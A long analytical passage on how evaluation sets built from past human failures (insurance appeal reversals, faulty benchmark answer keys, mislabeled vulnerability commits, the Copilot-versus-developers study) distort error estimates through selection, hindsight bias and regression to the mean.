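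Suppose a plaintiff sues for $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $15,000. If both sides think the plaintiff has a 90% chance of winning, the plaintiff expects to gain $75,000 from a trial and the defendant expects to lose $105,000. Both would be better off settling for a sum in between. But if the plaintiff estimates the chance at 70% and the defendant at 35%, the plaintiff expects to gain $55,000 and the defendant expects to lose $50,000. No settlement suits both, so they go to trial. With these costs, a trial happens only when the plaintiff's estimate is more than 30 percentage points above the defendant's.

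Such large disagreements are most likely when a case is close. Both sides can usually see who will win a clear case, so they settle it. Priest and Klein concluded that if the sides have the same amount at stake and estimate their chances fairly accurately, plaintiffs will win about half of trials, even when most disputes clearly favor one side. We could then infer almost nothing about the disputes that settled from the win rate at trial.

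Critics have mostly objected to the 50% figure. Priest and Klein accepted that it fails when one side has more to lose. For example, a company that fears a damaging precedent may settle the cases it expects to lose and fight the ones it expects to win. Shavell (1996), in *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible*, showed that any win rate is possible if one side has information the other lacks. Eisenberg (1990), in *Testing the Selection Effect*, compared the 50% prediction with results from US federal courts and found that win rates differed considerably between types of case.

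Klerman and Lee (2014), in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, challenge the broader conclusion that win rates are uninformative. They argue that selection is usually partial, so the cases that reach trial still reflect the law to some extent. This seems right, and it suggests treating reversal rates as weak evidence instead of ignoring them. The strength of that evidence depends on who appeals and what happened to those who didn't.

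### Insurance denials in Medicare Advantage

Appeals against health insurers show how large the gap can be. Medicare is the US government's health insurance program, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Private companies run a version of it called Medicare Advantage, and they often require doctors to get approval, called prior authorization, before providing a treatment. The health policy organization KFF compiles the results, most recently in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026).

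| Stage in 2024 | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million | |
| Denied in full or in part | 4.1 million | 7.7% |
| Appealed | About 470,000 | 11.5% |
| Overturned in full or in part | About 380,000 | 80.7% |

It is tempting to conclude that about 80% of denials were wrong. But the insurers overturned only about 9.3% of all denials (11.5% × 80.7%), and nobody appealed the other 3.6 million. Suppose, to keep the calculation simple, that every overturned denial was an error and every denial upheld on appeal was correct. The error rate among all denials is then:

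9.3% + (88.5% × the error rate among denials that nobody appealed)

The appeal figures are compatible with an overall error rate anywhere from 9.3%, if none of the unappealed denials were wrong, to 97.8%, if all of them were. The rate would be 80.7% only if unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones.

That premise may be wrong. Patients and doctors are more likely to appeal when they think they have a strong case, which would make the error rate lower among unappealed denials. But some people with strong cases are too ill to appeal, don't know that they can, or pay for the care themselves. Some appeals also succeed because the doctor supplies paperwork that was missing from the first request.

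Reversal rates are an equally poor way to compare insurers. KFF found that patients and doctors appealed only 1.6% of Kaiser's denials, and Kaiser overturned 51.0% of those. Centene overturned 95.5% of its appealed denials. Centene may deny more requests wrongly, but it may also receive stronger appeals or reconsider them more generously. KFF also found that in 2023, customers with private plans from the government's insurance marketplaces appealed about 1% of denied claims for in-network care, and insurers upheld 56% of the denials they appealed.

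Appeals also reveal mistakes in only one direction. If an insurer approves a treatment that it should have refused, the patient has no reason to appeal. A test built from overturned denials could show whether an AI system refuses too much, but it would contain no examples of wrongly approved treatments.

Researchers can learn about unappealed denials by examining a random sample of all denials. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) did this for the denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. The sample included 247 eligible prior authorization denials. Specialists in Medicare's rules reviewed the files, and physicians judged whether the treatment was necessary in cases that depended on it.

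The investigators estimated that 13.3% of the denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules, with a 95% range of 8.9% to 19.3%. According to KFF, insurers overturned more than 80% of appealed denials in the same year. The sample covers only one week, and the investigators could not always tell whether the government would have allowed an insurer's stricter criteria. Even so, the two figures are too far apart for the success rate of appeals to be a good estimate of the error rate among denials.

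The same investigation provides a rare measurement of how often errors are later recorded as reversals. The 15 insurers issued about 12,270 eligible denials that week, of which an estimated 1,631 were for requests that met the rules. Within three months, the insurers had reversed about 343 of these, or 21%. A test maker who collected reversals would have missed roughly four out of five of these errors. In the sample, the insurers reversed every such denial that someone appealed, so most of the missed errors appear to have gone unreversed because nobody appealed them.

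### The alleged 90% error rate

In November 2023 the estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) concerns nH Predict, an algorithm that compares patients with a database of six million others to predict how much care they will need after leaving the hospital. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used it to cut off payment for nursing and rehabilitation, knowing it had a "90% error rate."

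The plaintiffs base this figure on their belief that insurers or federal administrative law judges reverse more than 90% of denials. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. The 90% presumably refers to appealed denials, since an appeal cannot overturn a denial that nobody appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, there would then be about 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and these figures don't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. The low appeal rate helps the plaintiffs argue that patients give up, but it also means that the 90% describes very few cases.

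The 0.2% appeal rate comes from marketplace plans. AIS Health's *ACA Marketplace Plans Deny Over 16% of In-Network Claims in 2021* (2023) reports 90,599 appeals against more than 48 million denied claims. The appeal rate for prior authorization denials in Medicare Advantage was far higher, at 7.5% in 2019 and 11.5% in 2024. Even at the 2024 rate, a 90% success rate on appeal would mean that insurers had overturned only about 10% of denials.

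The source of the 90% is also unclear. In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the plaintiffs repeat it and add that insurers reverse more than 80% of prior authorization denials on appeal. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the alleged error rate and suggests that the reversal figure covers the whole Medicare Advantage market, including other companies' plans. BenefitsPRO (2023), a trade publication, reported the 90% as the share of appeals that succeed before administrative law judges. Patients reach a judge only at the fourth of five stages, after two unsuccessful appeals, so a figure from that stage would describe an even smaller and more determined group.

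Finding nH Predict's error rate would require comparing its predictions with the care that patients turned out to need. An error rate for denials would leave out any predictions about patients whose care UnitedHealth went on to cover. Suppose the algorithm makes 10,000 predictions, and the company then denies 1,000 patients further care. If 100 of them appeal and 90 win, the company has reversed 90% of the appealed denials and 9% of all denials, and the reversals involve 0.9% of the predictions.

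The two sides also disagree about how much the algorithm influenced the decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a planning tool and maintains that only physicians can deny coverage. The plaintiffs allege that managers expected employees to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the predicted length and punished those who didn't. If the plaintiffs are right, a wrongful denial is fairly good evidence of a bad prediction, but on UnitedHealth's account the mistake may have been the physician's. No trial has settled the matter. The magistrate judge's *Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) calls for the case to be ready for trial by December 2027.

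Gene Lokken, whose estate is the lead plaintiff, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his care in a nursing facility after about three weeks and rejected his appeal. If that denial was a mistake, as his family maintains, a test built from overturned denials would not include it.

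## When the record of an error is itself mistaken

A test built from recorded failures can miss real errors and include decisions that were right. A reviewer may overturn a sound decision, a database may list the wrong code change as the cause of a bug, and an expert who knows that a patient came to harm may find fault with reasonable care. An AI system may then lose marks for a correct answer.

### Three standards for calling something an error

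*Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that used a fictional case with two endings. A trainee doctor sees a patient who is short of breath, assumes pneumonia and prescribes antibiotics without considering a blood clot in the lungs. The patient recovers in one ending and, in the other, gets worse because there was a clot.

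Whether the trainee made an error depends on the standard:

- **Foresight:** the decision was wrong given what the person knew, or could have found out, at the time. By this standard the trainee made the same error in both versions, because a careful doctor would have considered a clot.
- **Hindsight:** the decision was wrong given what people know now. The diagnosis of pneumonia was wrong only in the version with the clot.
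- **Authority:** someone with the power to overrule the decision did so. Neither version counts until a supervisor or a disciplinary board rules against the trainee, and that ruling could itself be mistaken.

Many recorded failures count as errors by one standard but not another. In AppealCase and in insurance appeals, some reversals followed new information, so the original decision may have been right on the evidence available at the time. Conversely, a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody has made an error by the foresight standard, but it will not appear in any crash report.

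A redo task puts the AI in the person's original position, so the fair standard is foresight, which means judging the answer only by what was known at the time. If the reference answer depends on something that came out later, the AI can match it only by luck or memory. But records rarely apply this standard, since they usually exist because something went wrong or somebody won an appeal. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* points out that reviewers decide in retrospect whether a doctor made an error, when they have more information about the correct diagnosis.

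### The arithmetic of review

Reviewers make mistakes even when they agree on a standard. Suppose they examine 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are wrong, and reverse 80% of the wrong ones and 3% of the right ones.

| | Reversed | Upheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Right decisions | 28.5 | 921.5 | 950 |
| Total | 68.5 | 931.5 | 1,000 |

These reviewers judge 96% of the decisions correctly, yet about 42% of the decisions they reverse had been right (28.5 ÷ 68.5). Right decisions outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1, so even a low rate of mistaken reversals produces many of them.

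If a test maker turned the reversals into tasks and used the reviewers' rulings as the answers, an AI system that judged every case correctly would score 58%, while a system that made all the same mistakes as the reviewers would score 100%.

A smaller share of reversals are mistaken when more of the decisions under review are wrong. If people appeal mostly when they have a strong case, and 30% of the appealed decisions are wrong, the same reviewers would reverse 240 wrong decisions and 21 right ones out of 1,000. Only 8% of the reversals would be mistaken. A reversal from a routine check of ordinary work is therefore weaker evidence of error than one from appeals like these.

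Someone who knows how often the reviewers err can correct the total. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for this, which its authors apply to people who grade AI answers. Applied to the example, it is:

true error rate = (share reversed − 3%) ÷ (80% − 3%) = (6.85% − 3%) ÷ 77% = 5%

This recovers the figure of 50 wrong decisions out of 1,000, but it doesn't identify which reversals were mistaken, so a test maker can't use it to remove them.

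### Disagreement and faulty answer keys

A decision is reversed only if a reviewer disagrees with it, which happens when either the original decision-maker or the reviewer is wrong. If the original decisions are usually right, a large share of the disagreements come from the reviewer's mistakes. The same reasoning applies to any set of cases chosen because two judgments differ, including questions on which an AI model and an answer key disagree.

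*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow et al., 2025) measured this effect on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems. One of its questions describes 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but the answer key has 2. The researchers gave 300 SVAMP questions to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They found 27 badly written questions and three with wrong answers in the key, so 10% were faulty. On average, a model got 18.8 questions wrong on the original set but only 4.3 after the researchers cleaned it. Faulty questions accounted for about 77% of the models' apparent errors.

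The true difference may be somewhat smaller than 10% versus 77%, because this method cannot find faulty questions on which every model happened to match the key. Still, a new test built from the SVAMP questions that models failed would have consisted mostly of faulty questions.

If a question set has few faults to begin with, they account for few of the models' apparent errors. In a set of 270 high-school mathematics questions, Vendrow and colleagues found only two faulty ones, which accounted for 5% of the models' errors. *Physics* (2025) reports a similar result for university-level problems whose answers had already been audited. Two models were both marked wrong on the same 301 problems and gave matching answers to 168 of them, which suggested that the key might be wrong. The researchers checked 157 of the 168 and confirmed only six errors in the key.

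Test makers sometimes deliberately choose questions on which models disagree with the answer key. To make *Humanity's Last Exam* very hard, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) rejected questions that existing models answered correctly. A question with a wrong key passes this filter easily, because a model that solves it appears to fail. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions from the exam had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. That rate is high, but some of the errors may have arisen because the questions are hard to write and check. Nobody can say how much the filter contributed without an audit of the rejected questions.

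### Mislabeled software flaws

Software records contain similar mistakes. A developer who repairs a security flaw may also rename a variable or tidy a neighboring function in the same commit. A program that treats every changed line as part of the flaw would label harmless code as vulnerable. In a detection task, an AI system would lose points for correctly calling that code safe. In SusVibes, where an agent deletes a block that covers every line the fix changed, an unrelated edit could make the deletion larger than necessary.

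Identifying the commit that introduced a flaw is harder still, since the last commit to edit a vulnerable line may only have reformatted it. In *VULCONTEXTBENCH*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked for such mistakes by hand while building a test in which an AI agent examines a commit and cites the code that shows whether it introduced a vulnerability. They took 307 candidate commits from six existing collections and from their own search of flaws disclosed in 2026, and kept only those that met four criteria.

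| Criterion | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| The flaw has a CVE entry, and a later commit removes it | Cases without a trustworthy fix, which would leave nobody able to check the label |
| The commit is the true origin of the flaw | Commits that were only the last to edit code that was already vulnerable |
| The commit really changed the vulnerable code | Renaming, reformatting, importing a whole project, and earlier fixes that were incomplete |
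| An attacker could reach the flaw in that version | Flaws that became exploitable only after a later change |

Only 111 of the 307 candidates (36%) passed the audit. The most common failure was blaming the last commit to touch the vulnerable lines. The audit shows that a test maker should check these labels before relying on them. The 64% failure rate may not hold for all such labels, because the candidates weren't a random sample and some collections check their labels more carefully than others. The criterion about attackers is also stricter than some tests need.

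Even with the right commit, a test may accept only the original developer's solution. Five experts found this fault in some SusVibes tasks, and OpenAI found faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems. Such tests lower a stronger agent's score more. Suppose that five of 100 tasks have tests that reject any secure solution except the developer's, and that the agent never writes that one. An agent that writes secure code 20% of the time would lose about one point. An agent that does so 95% of the time would lose nearly five and appear to fail about ten tasks, about half of them because of faulty tests.

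### How a known outcome changes the verdict

Hindsight can make an ordinary decision look like an obvious mistake. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments. Students at two Israeli universities read a description of about 150 words of an unfamiliar event, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some were also told how the event had ended, although three-quarters of these endings were false. All the students then estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes.

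Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using four events, and tested four possible endings each time. This gave 24 comparisons between people who had read a particular ending and people who had read none. In all 24, learning the ending made it seem more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. For example, one group of students who had read no ending gave the British a 33.8% chance of victory, while those who had read that the British won gave them a 57.2% chance.

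Trying to ignore the ending barely helped. In a second experiment, 80 students read an ending but had to answer as they would have without it, and their answers still shifted toward it by an average of 9.2 points. Another 94 students had to predict the answers of people who hadn't read an ending. Those who had read one themselves shifted their predictions toward it by an average of 8.7 points.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page that tracks attempts to repeat the study, lists one successful replication and two failed ones. The successful replication, from 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a moderate effect.

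Experts reviewing cases in their own field can also be swayed by the outcome. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anesthesiologists to judge 21 cases in which a patient had been injured. For each case, the researchers wrote a second version that changed only the severity of the injury, from temporary to permanent or the reverse. Each reviewer saw one version of each case and did not know the purpose of the study. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to permanent, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was changed to temporary.

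The outcome also affected how supervisors judged the trainee with the pneumonia patient. Sixty-two supervisors graded the reasoning in six such cases on a ten-point scale, where 6 is a pass. The same reasoning averaged 6.26, a pass, when the patient recovered and 5.25, a fail, when the patient did not.

A bad outcome could reasonably lower someone's opinion of a decision, because it may reveal something that the file omits. That doesn't explain these results, since the researchers had only switched the endings. Participants in Baron and Hershey's (1988) experiments also understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision-maker. Those who were asked said that outcomes should not affect their ratings, but outcomes affected them anyway.

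Recorded failures are mostly cases that ended badly, so reviewers who know the outcomes are likely to judge too harshly. If that harshness doubled the rate of mistaken reversals in the earlier example from 3% to 6%, 59% of the reversed decisions would have been right.

### Tasks written after the event

Hindsight also affects which facts people think are important. Fischhoff's description of the war included the statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses." Students who hadn't read an ending rated its relevance at 4.28 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.78 for those who read that the British had won and 4.11 for those who read that the Gurkhas had won.

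Someone who writes a test task from an old case has the same difficulty. The doctor on duty might have had dozens of facts about the patient, most of them irrelevant, while several other patients waited. The task writer, who knows about the clot, may reduce this to a short summary that includes a recent long flight and leaves out the cough going around the patient's office. Each fact could be accurate, but the writer has already done much of the diagnosis by choosing them. An AI system might then solve the task easily and still miss a similar clot in an ordinary clinic.

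Li and colleagues provide a rough measure of how much such a selection can help. For each commit, two AI agents that knew about the flaw proposed the code needed to recognize it, and a human annotator made the final choice. GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, then identified the vulnerability 27% of the time when it saw only the commit and 75% when it also saw the selected code. Part of this gain comes from having more information, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of removing irrelevant code.

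A separate experiment shows that finding the relevant facts is itself hard. When agents had to search the whole project, GPT-5.5 opened 73% of the relevant code but cited only 36% as evidence. The other six models opened more of it but cited less.

Redo tasks that restore a whole software project avoid much of this problem, because the agent has to find the relevant code itself. Tasks based on summaries are more vulnerable to it. A summary can also make a task harder than the original. CloudIR-Bench, for example, leaves out internal data that the engineers used, so test makers cannot assume that the errors cancel out.

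### What re-review and executable tests can fix

Checking the records again removes most of the mistakes if the second check is independent of the first. Suppose new reviewers with the same error rates examine the 68.5 reversals from the earlier example. They would confirm 32 of the 40 real errors and about one of the 28.5 mistaken reversals, so only about 3% of the remaining tasks would be faulty. They would also discard eight real errors, in addition to the ten that the original reviewers missed.

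Independence is hard to achieve, however, because the new reviewers often read the same incomplete file and know the same bad outcome. If they confirmed half of the mistaken reversals for these reasons, 31% of the remaining tasks would still be faulty.

Some cases also stay unresolved. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts, with help from AI models, recheck all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They approved 668 without changes and repaired 1,143, but could not settle the other 689, for reasons such as continuing disagreement between experts or a need for more specialized knowledge. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the new version. Rechecking can also introduce mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues compared their corrections with another team's on 100 questions and found one correct answer that the other team's expert had accidentally changed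 to a wrong one.

Executable tests depend less on opinion. Chen and colleagues accepted a commit as the origin of a flaw only if a program triggered the flaw in that version and not in the one before. Hindsight cannot change that result. Li and colleagues name running real attacks as a natural next step for their own work. But such tests need a program that triggers the flaw, and nobody can rerun a diagnosis or a court case in the same way. They also show only that the code was vulnerable. If the attack relies on a technique that nobody knew when the developer wrote the code, the developer made no error by the foresight standard.

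For cases that depend on human judgment, test makers could hide the outcome from the reviewers. But reviewers who know that every case comes from a list of failures can guess that it ended badly. They would also need to see cases that ended well, which a task set built only from failures leaves out.

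## Why a score on human failures does not compare AI with people

An AI system that fails a third of the tasks in a set built from past human failures has done better on those tasks than the people who originally attempted them, since they failed every one. *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (Asare, Nagappan and Asokan, 2022) drew a conclusion of this kind about Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers. Copilot has changed a great deal since then, but the same reasoning could apply to any test built from past mistakes.

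### The Copilot study

Earlier research had found that Copilot wrote insecure code about 40% of the time on prompts designed to invite security flaws. Asare and colleagues argued that no one could decide whether to adopt Copilot from this figure alone, because it included no comparison with human developers, so they set out to make that comparison.

They started with Big-Vul, a collection of 4,432 fixes for security flaws in C and C++ software. Copilot could fill only one gap at a time, so they kept the 2,226 fixes that changed a single block of code in a single file. They then worked backward from the most recent until they had 153. For each fix, they deleted the vulnerable lines and everything after them from the flawed file, then recorded what Copilot suggested next.

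Of the 153 suggestions, 66 exactly matched either the developer's flawed code or the later fix. Three graduate students examined the other 87 without knowing which version had the flaw and judged 24 close enough to one version to count as a match.

| Copilot's suggestion | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the flaw | 51 | 33.3% |
| Matched the known fix | 39 | 25.5% |
| Matched neither | 63 | 41.2% |

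Asare and colleagues concluded that Copilot is "not as bad as human developers at introducing vulnerabilities in code."

### The inference, premise by premise

The argument has two premises, an intermediate conclusion and a final one:

1. In each of the 153 situations, a developer wrote a security flaw.
2. Copilot repeated the developer's flaw in only 51 of them.
3. Copilot therefore made fewer security mistakes than the developers did in these situations.
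4. Copilot is therefore less likely than developers to introduce security flaws.

The two premises are sound, apart from any errors in the records. The intermediate conclusion is less certain because nobody knows how many of the 63 unmatched suggestions were flawed. Copilot failed 33% of the tasks if none were, and 75% (114 of 153) if all were. The other suggestions could also contain new flaws, which the researchers did not look for. Still, Copilot probably did not fail all 153 tasks.

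The final conclusion doesn't follow, because the developers' results in these situations don't show how they usually perform. They failed 100% of the time only because Asare and colleagues selected situations in which they had failed. Copilot could do no worse than tie with them. Almost any other developer of average skill would have beaten them too, as would the same developers on a better day.

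Suppose researchers reversed the experiment by collecting 153 cases in which Copilot had written a flaw and giving them to developers. The developers would probably avoid some of the flaws. The same argument would then lead to the opposite conclusion, that developers are better than Copilot, so the argument is faulty.

In their section on threats to validity, Asare and colleagues acknowledge that they know little about the security of the 63 unmatched suggestions. They also note that the original developers may have known about files that Copilot could not see, that Copilot may have seen some of the code in training, and that the results may not apply to other programming languages or tools. They don't mention that every case was chosen because the developers had failed it. Their reported margin of error of seven percentage points doesn't account for this. A larger sample of human failures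 would give a more precise estimate of how often Copilot repeats them, but the developers' error rate would still be 100%.

The paper also makes the weaker claim that Copilot is "not always as bad" as human developers. The 39 known fixes support that claim fairly well, because in each one a developer made a mistake and Copilot avoided it.

### Regression to the mean

A second developer would probably do better than the one who failed, because mistakes are partly bad luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *Regression to the mean* (Morton and Torgerson, 2005) explains that whenever researchers select a group for its extreme measurements and then measure it again, its average moves closer to that of the whole population. Researchers can easily mistake this change for the effect of a treatment.

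An example from Cambridge Blog is a blood pressure drug trial that admits only patients with a diastolic reading of at least 95. Some of these patients always have high blood pressure, while others happened to have a high reading that day. The group's average will therefore fall at the next reading even if the drug does nothing.

Developers' mistakes also come from a mix of hard tasks and bad luck. Suppose developers complete 100,000 tasks, 1,000 of them hard and 99,000 routine. They have a 20% chance of making a mistake on each hard task and a 0.2% chance on each routine one. A test maker then gives every failed task to a second group of equally skilled developers.

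| | Tasks | Errors by the first group | Errors when the second group redoes the failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1,000 | 200 | 40 |
| Routine | 99,000 | 198 | 0.4 |
| Total | 100,000 | 398 | About 40 |

The first group made mistakes on only 0.4% of its work, but it failed all 398 tasks in the test. The second group is equally skilled but fails about 10% of these tasks, so it looks ten times better. An AI system that failed 33% of them would also look better than the first group, although it would make more than three times as many mistakes as the second.

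The size of the improvement depends on how much of the original failure was luck. The second group would fail only 0.4% of the test if all 100,000 tasks were equally risky, but all of it if the first group had failed only on tasks that every developer gets wrong.

Real software is probably somewhere in between. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) found that commits that introduced vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel were typically broader and more complex than the commits that fixed them. This is weak evidence that difficulty played a part, because a fix is often a small change. A comparison with ordinary commits would be more informative.

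### Comparing the AI with a second person

A control group is one remedy for regression to the mean, according to Scientifically Sound's *More on regression to the mean* (2018). In the blood pressure trial, the control group would take a placebo. Its readings would also fall, so any additional fall among the patients who took the drug would be evidence that the drug works.

The equivalent for a failure-conditioned task set is a second-person baseline, the error rate of other people who attempt the same tasks. They should receive the same code and instructions as the AI system, face the same security tests, and not have seen the fix. Even a small baseline would help. If 50 developers each attempted a different task and five failed, the 95% range for the baseline would be about 4% to 21%. An AI system that failed 33% of a large set would then look worse than people.

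A second-person baseline is expensive because it requires paying skilled people to do real work. It may also underestimate human performance. The original developers often knew their project well, and newcomers might make mistakes simply because they don't know it.

Asare and colleagues ended their paper by calling for a study in which developers solve risky problems with and without an AI assistant, and they later ran one. Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023), in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, asked 25 people, mostly graduate students, to write a sign-in function and a function that processes a file of transactions. Each person used Copilot for only one of the two. The researchers scored each solution from 0 (every security weakness they were checking for) to 100 (none of them).

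Seventeen people produced working solutions to both problems. Eight wrote more secure code with Copilot and nine wrote more secure code without it. The average scores were almost the same, at 65.2 with Copilot and 66.3 without. Copilot seemed to help on the harder problem but not on the easier one, although the study was too small to confirm this.

Copilot had looked clearly better than the developers in the 153 earlier cases, who were included because they had failed, but it made almost no difference on average to people who started afresh. This contrast shows how much the choice of comparison matters. However, this study doesn't show how other people would have done on the 153 cases, because the researchers wrote two new problems for it and tested people using Copilot, not Copilot alone.

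Even a good second-person baseline can favor the AI. A person failed each task in the set, so the tasks are probably harder than average for people, but they may not be harder for an AI system. In the example with 100,000 tasks, developers fail 0.4% of all tasks but 10% of those in the test. If an AI system also fails 0.4% of all tasks, but its failures are unrelated to people's, it will fail about 0.4% of the test and look 25 times better than the second group, even though it is no better overall. Experiments are needed to find out how far AI systems and people struggle with the same tasks. In any case, a fair overall comparison must also include the tasks that people got right.

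### The missing half of the table

A two-by-two table shows what a failure-conditioned task set leaves out. It uses three error rates:

- **p** is the share of all tasks that people get wrong.
- **a** is the AI system's error rate on the tasks that people get wrong.
- **b** is its error rate on the tasks that people get right.

Each cell gives a share of all tasks.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
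|---|---|---|---|
| Person wrong | p(1 − a) | pa | p |
| Person right | (1 − p)(1 − b) | (1 − p)b | 1 − p |

A failure-conditioned task set covers only the "person wrong" row. It can therefore provide an estimate of a, but no information about b. The AI system's overall error rate depends on both, since it is the sum of the "AI wrong" column:

AI error rate = pa + (1 − p)b

Dividing by p gives the ratio of the AI's error rate to people's:

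ratio = a + b(1 − p) ÷ p

The AI makes fewer errors than people if this ratio is below 1, which means that:

b < p(1 − a) ÷ (1 − p)

Suppose people fail 0.4% of tasks (p) and the AI fails 80% of those same tasks (a). The 80% is roughly the share of Claude 4 Sonnet's working solutions on SusVibes that had a security flaw. Out of 100,000 tasks, people fail 400, and the AI fails 320 of those. To beat people overall, the AI must fail fewer than 80 of the 99,600 tasks that people got right, so its failure rate on those tasks (b) must be below about 0.08%.

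| b | AI errors where people failed | AI errors where people succeeded | Total | Ratio to people's 400 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 320 | 10 | 330 | 0.8 |
| 0.08% | 320 | 80 | 400 | 1.0 |
| 0.5% | 320 | 498 | 818 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 320 | 996 | 1,316 | 3.3 |

If the AI fails 1% of the tasks that people get right (b = 1%), it makes 3.3 times as many mistakes as people overall. These tasks outnumber the ones people fail by 249 to 1, so a small error rate on them produces more mistakes than a large error rate on the rest.

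Even a perfect score on the test would not prove that the AI is better than people. If a were zero and b were 1%, the AI would avoid all 400 human mistakes but make 996 new ones, about 2.5 times as many as people. In the Copilot study, a was between 33% and 75%, assuming that the suggestions matching the known fix had no other flaws. With p at 0.4%, Copilot would then beat developers only if b were below a limit between 0.10% and 0.27%, depending on a. Asare and colleagues could not measure b, because their sample contained no tasks that developers had done safely.

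### How often developers introduce flaws

The figure of 0.4% for p is close to the rate that Perl, Dechand and colleagues (2015), in *VCCFinder*, measured in 66 C and C++ projects. They traced 718 recorded flaws to 640 vulnerability-introducing commits, out of 170,860. They checked 96 of the 640 by hand and found only three wrongly identified. They call the remaining commits "unclassified" instead of safe, since some may contain flaws that nobody has found.

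Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction*, collected similar data for the Linux kernel and FFmpeg, a program that processes audio and video. The last two columns of this table again assume that a is 80%.

| Software | Commits | Commits that introduced a known flaw | p | The AI beats people if b is below | Ratio if b is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
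| 66 C and C++ projects | 170,860 | 640 | 0.37% | 0.08% | 3.5 |
| Linux kernel | 993,704 | 4,614 | 0.46% | 0.09% | 2.9 |
| FFmpeg | 88,178 | 5,101 | 5.8% | 1.2% | 0.96 |

An AI system with the same values of a and b would get the same score on human failures for both projects, but it would make about three times as many mistakes as people on the Linux kernel and slightly fewer than people on FFmpeg.

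Some of the difference between the two projects may come from how researchers identified the commits. For Linux, Nguyen and colleagues used notes in which developers named the commit they were fixing. FFmpeg has no such convention, so the researchers traced the changed lines back through the project's history, which is less reliable.

Recording rules also affect p. The Linux kernel's 2024 policy change increased its CVE entries about tenfold, according to Przymus and colleagues. If a change like this raised the measured p from 0.4% to 4%, the limit on b would rise from 0.08% to 0.83%, even if developers were making as many mistakes as before.

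The comparison is fair only if evaluators count the AI's flaws the same way as the human ones. The human figure includes only flaws that someone found and recorded, often years later. If evaluators examine the AI's code closely and count every flaw, they will include some that would never have received a CVE entry, which makes the AI look worse. Task size also matters, because p in this table is a rate per commit, while a SusVibes task requires a whole feature. The limit of 0.08% therefore illustrates how low b might have to be and is not an estimate for any particular system.

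Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by comparing ordinary work directly. *SWE-chat* (2026) compares commits from real users of AI coding agents, using the scanning tool Semgrep to count new security warnings. The rate was 0.47 per 1,000 lines in "vibe-coded" commits, which rely on the agent to write the code, 0.15 in commits that people and agents wrote together, and 0.12 in commits that people wrote alone.

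By this measure, AI agents introduced almost four times as many flaws per line as people, the opposite of what the Copilot study seemed to show. The comparison is imperfect because people may give agents different kinds of work from what they do themselves, and many Semgrep warnings are harmless. But it includes work that people did safely, so the human error rate is measured rather than produced by the selection.

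### Rechecking only the disagreements

Medical researchers face a related problem when they compare a new diagnostic test with an older, imperfect one. If the two tests disagree about a patient, the older one may be wrong. Some researchers therefore use a more accurate method to recheck only the patients on whom the tests disagree, and correct the older test's results where necessary. This practice is called discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution.

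The US Food and Drug Administration advises against it in *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), using an example with 220 patients.

| Results of the two tests | Patients | New test was right |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 211 | 204 |
| Disagree | 9 | 8 |
| Total | 220 | 212 |

The two tests agree on 95.9% of patients. Rechecking the nine disagreements shows that the new test was right about eight. The researchers count those eight as agreements, which raises the apparent agreement to 99.5% (219 of 220). But both tests were wrong about seven of the patients on whom they agreed, and nobody rechecked those. The new test was actually right about 96.4% of patients.

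This procedure can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse, so it can only improve the new test's apparent performance or leave it unchanged. The FDA notes that even flipping a coin to settle the disagreements would raise the apparent agreement. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (Lipman and Astles, 1998) found that the procedure usually overstates how well a test performs.

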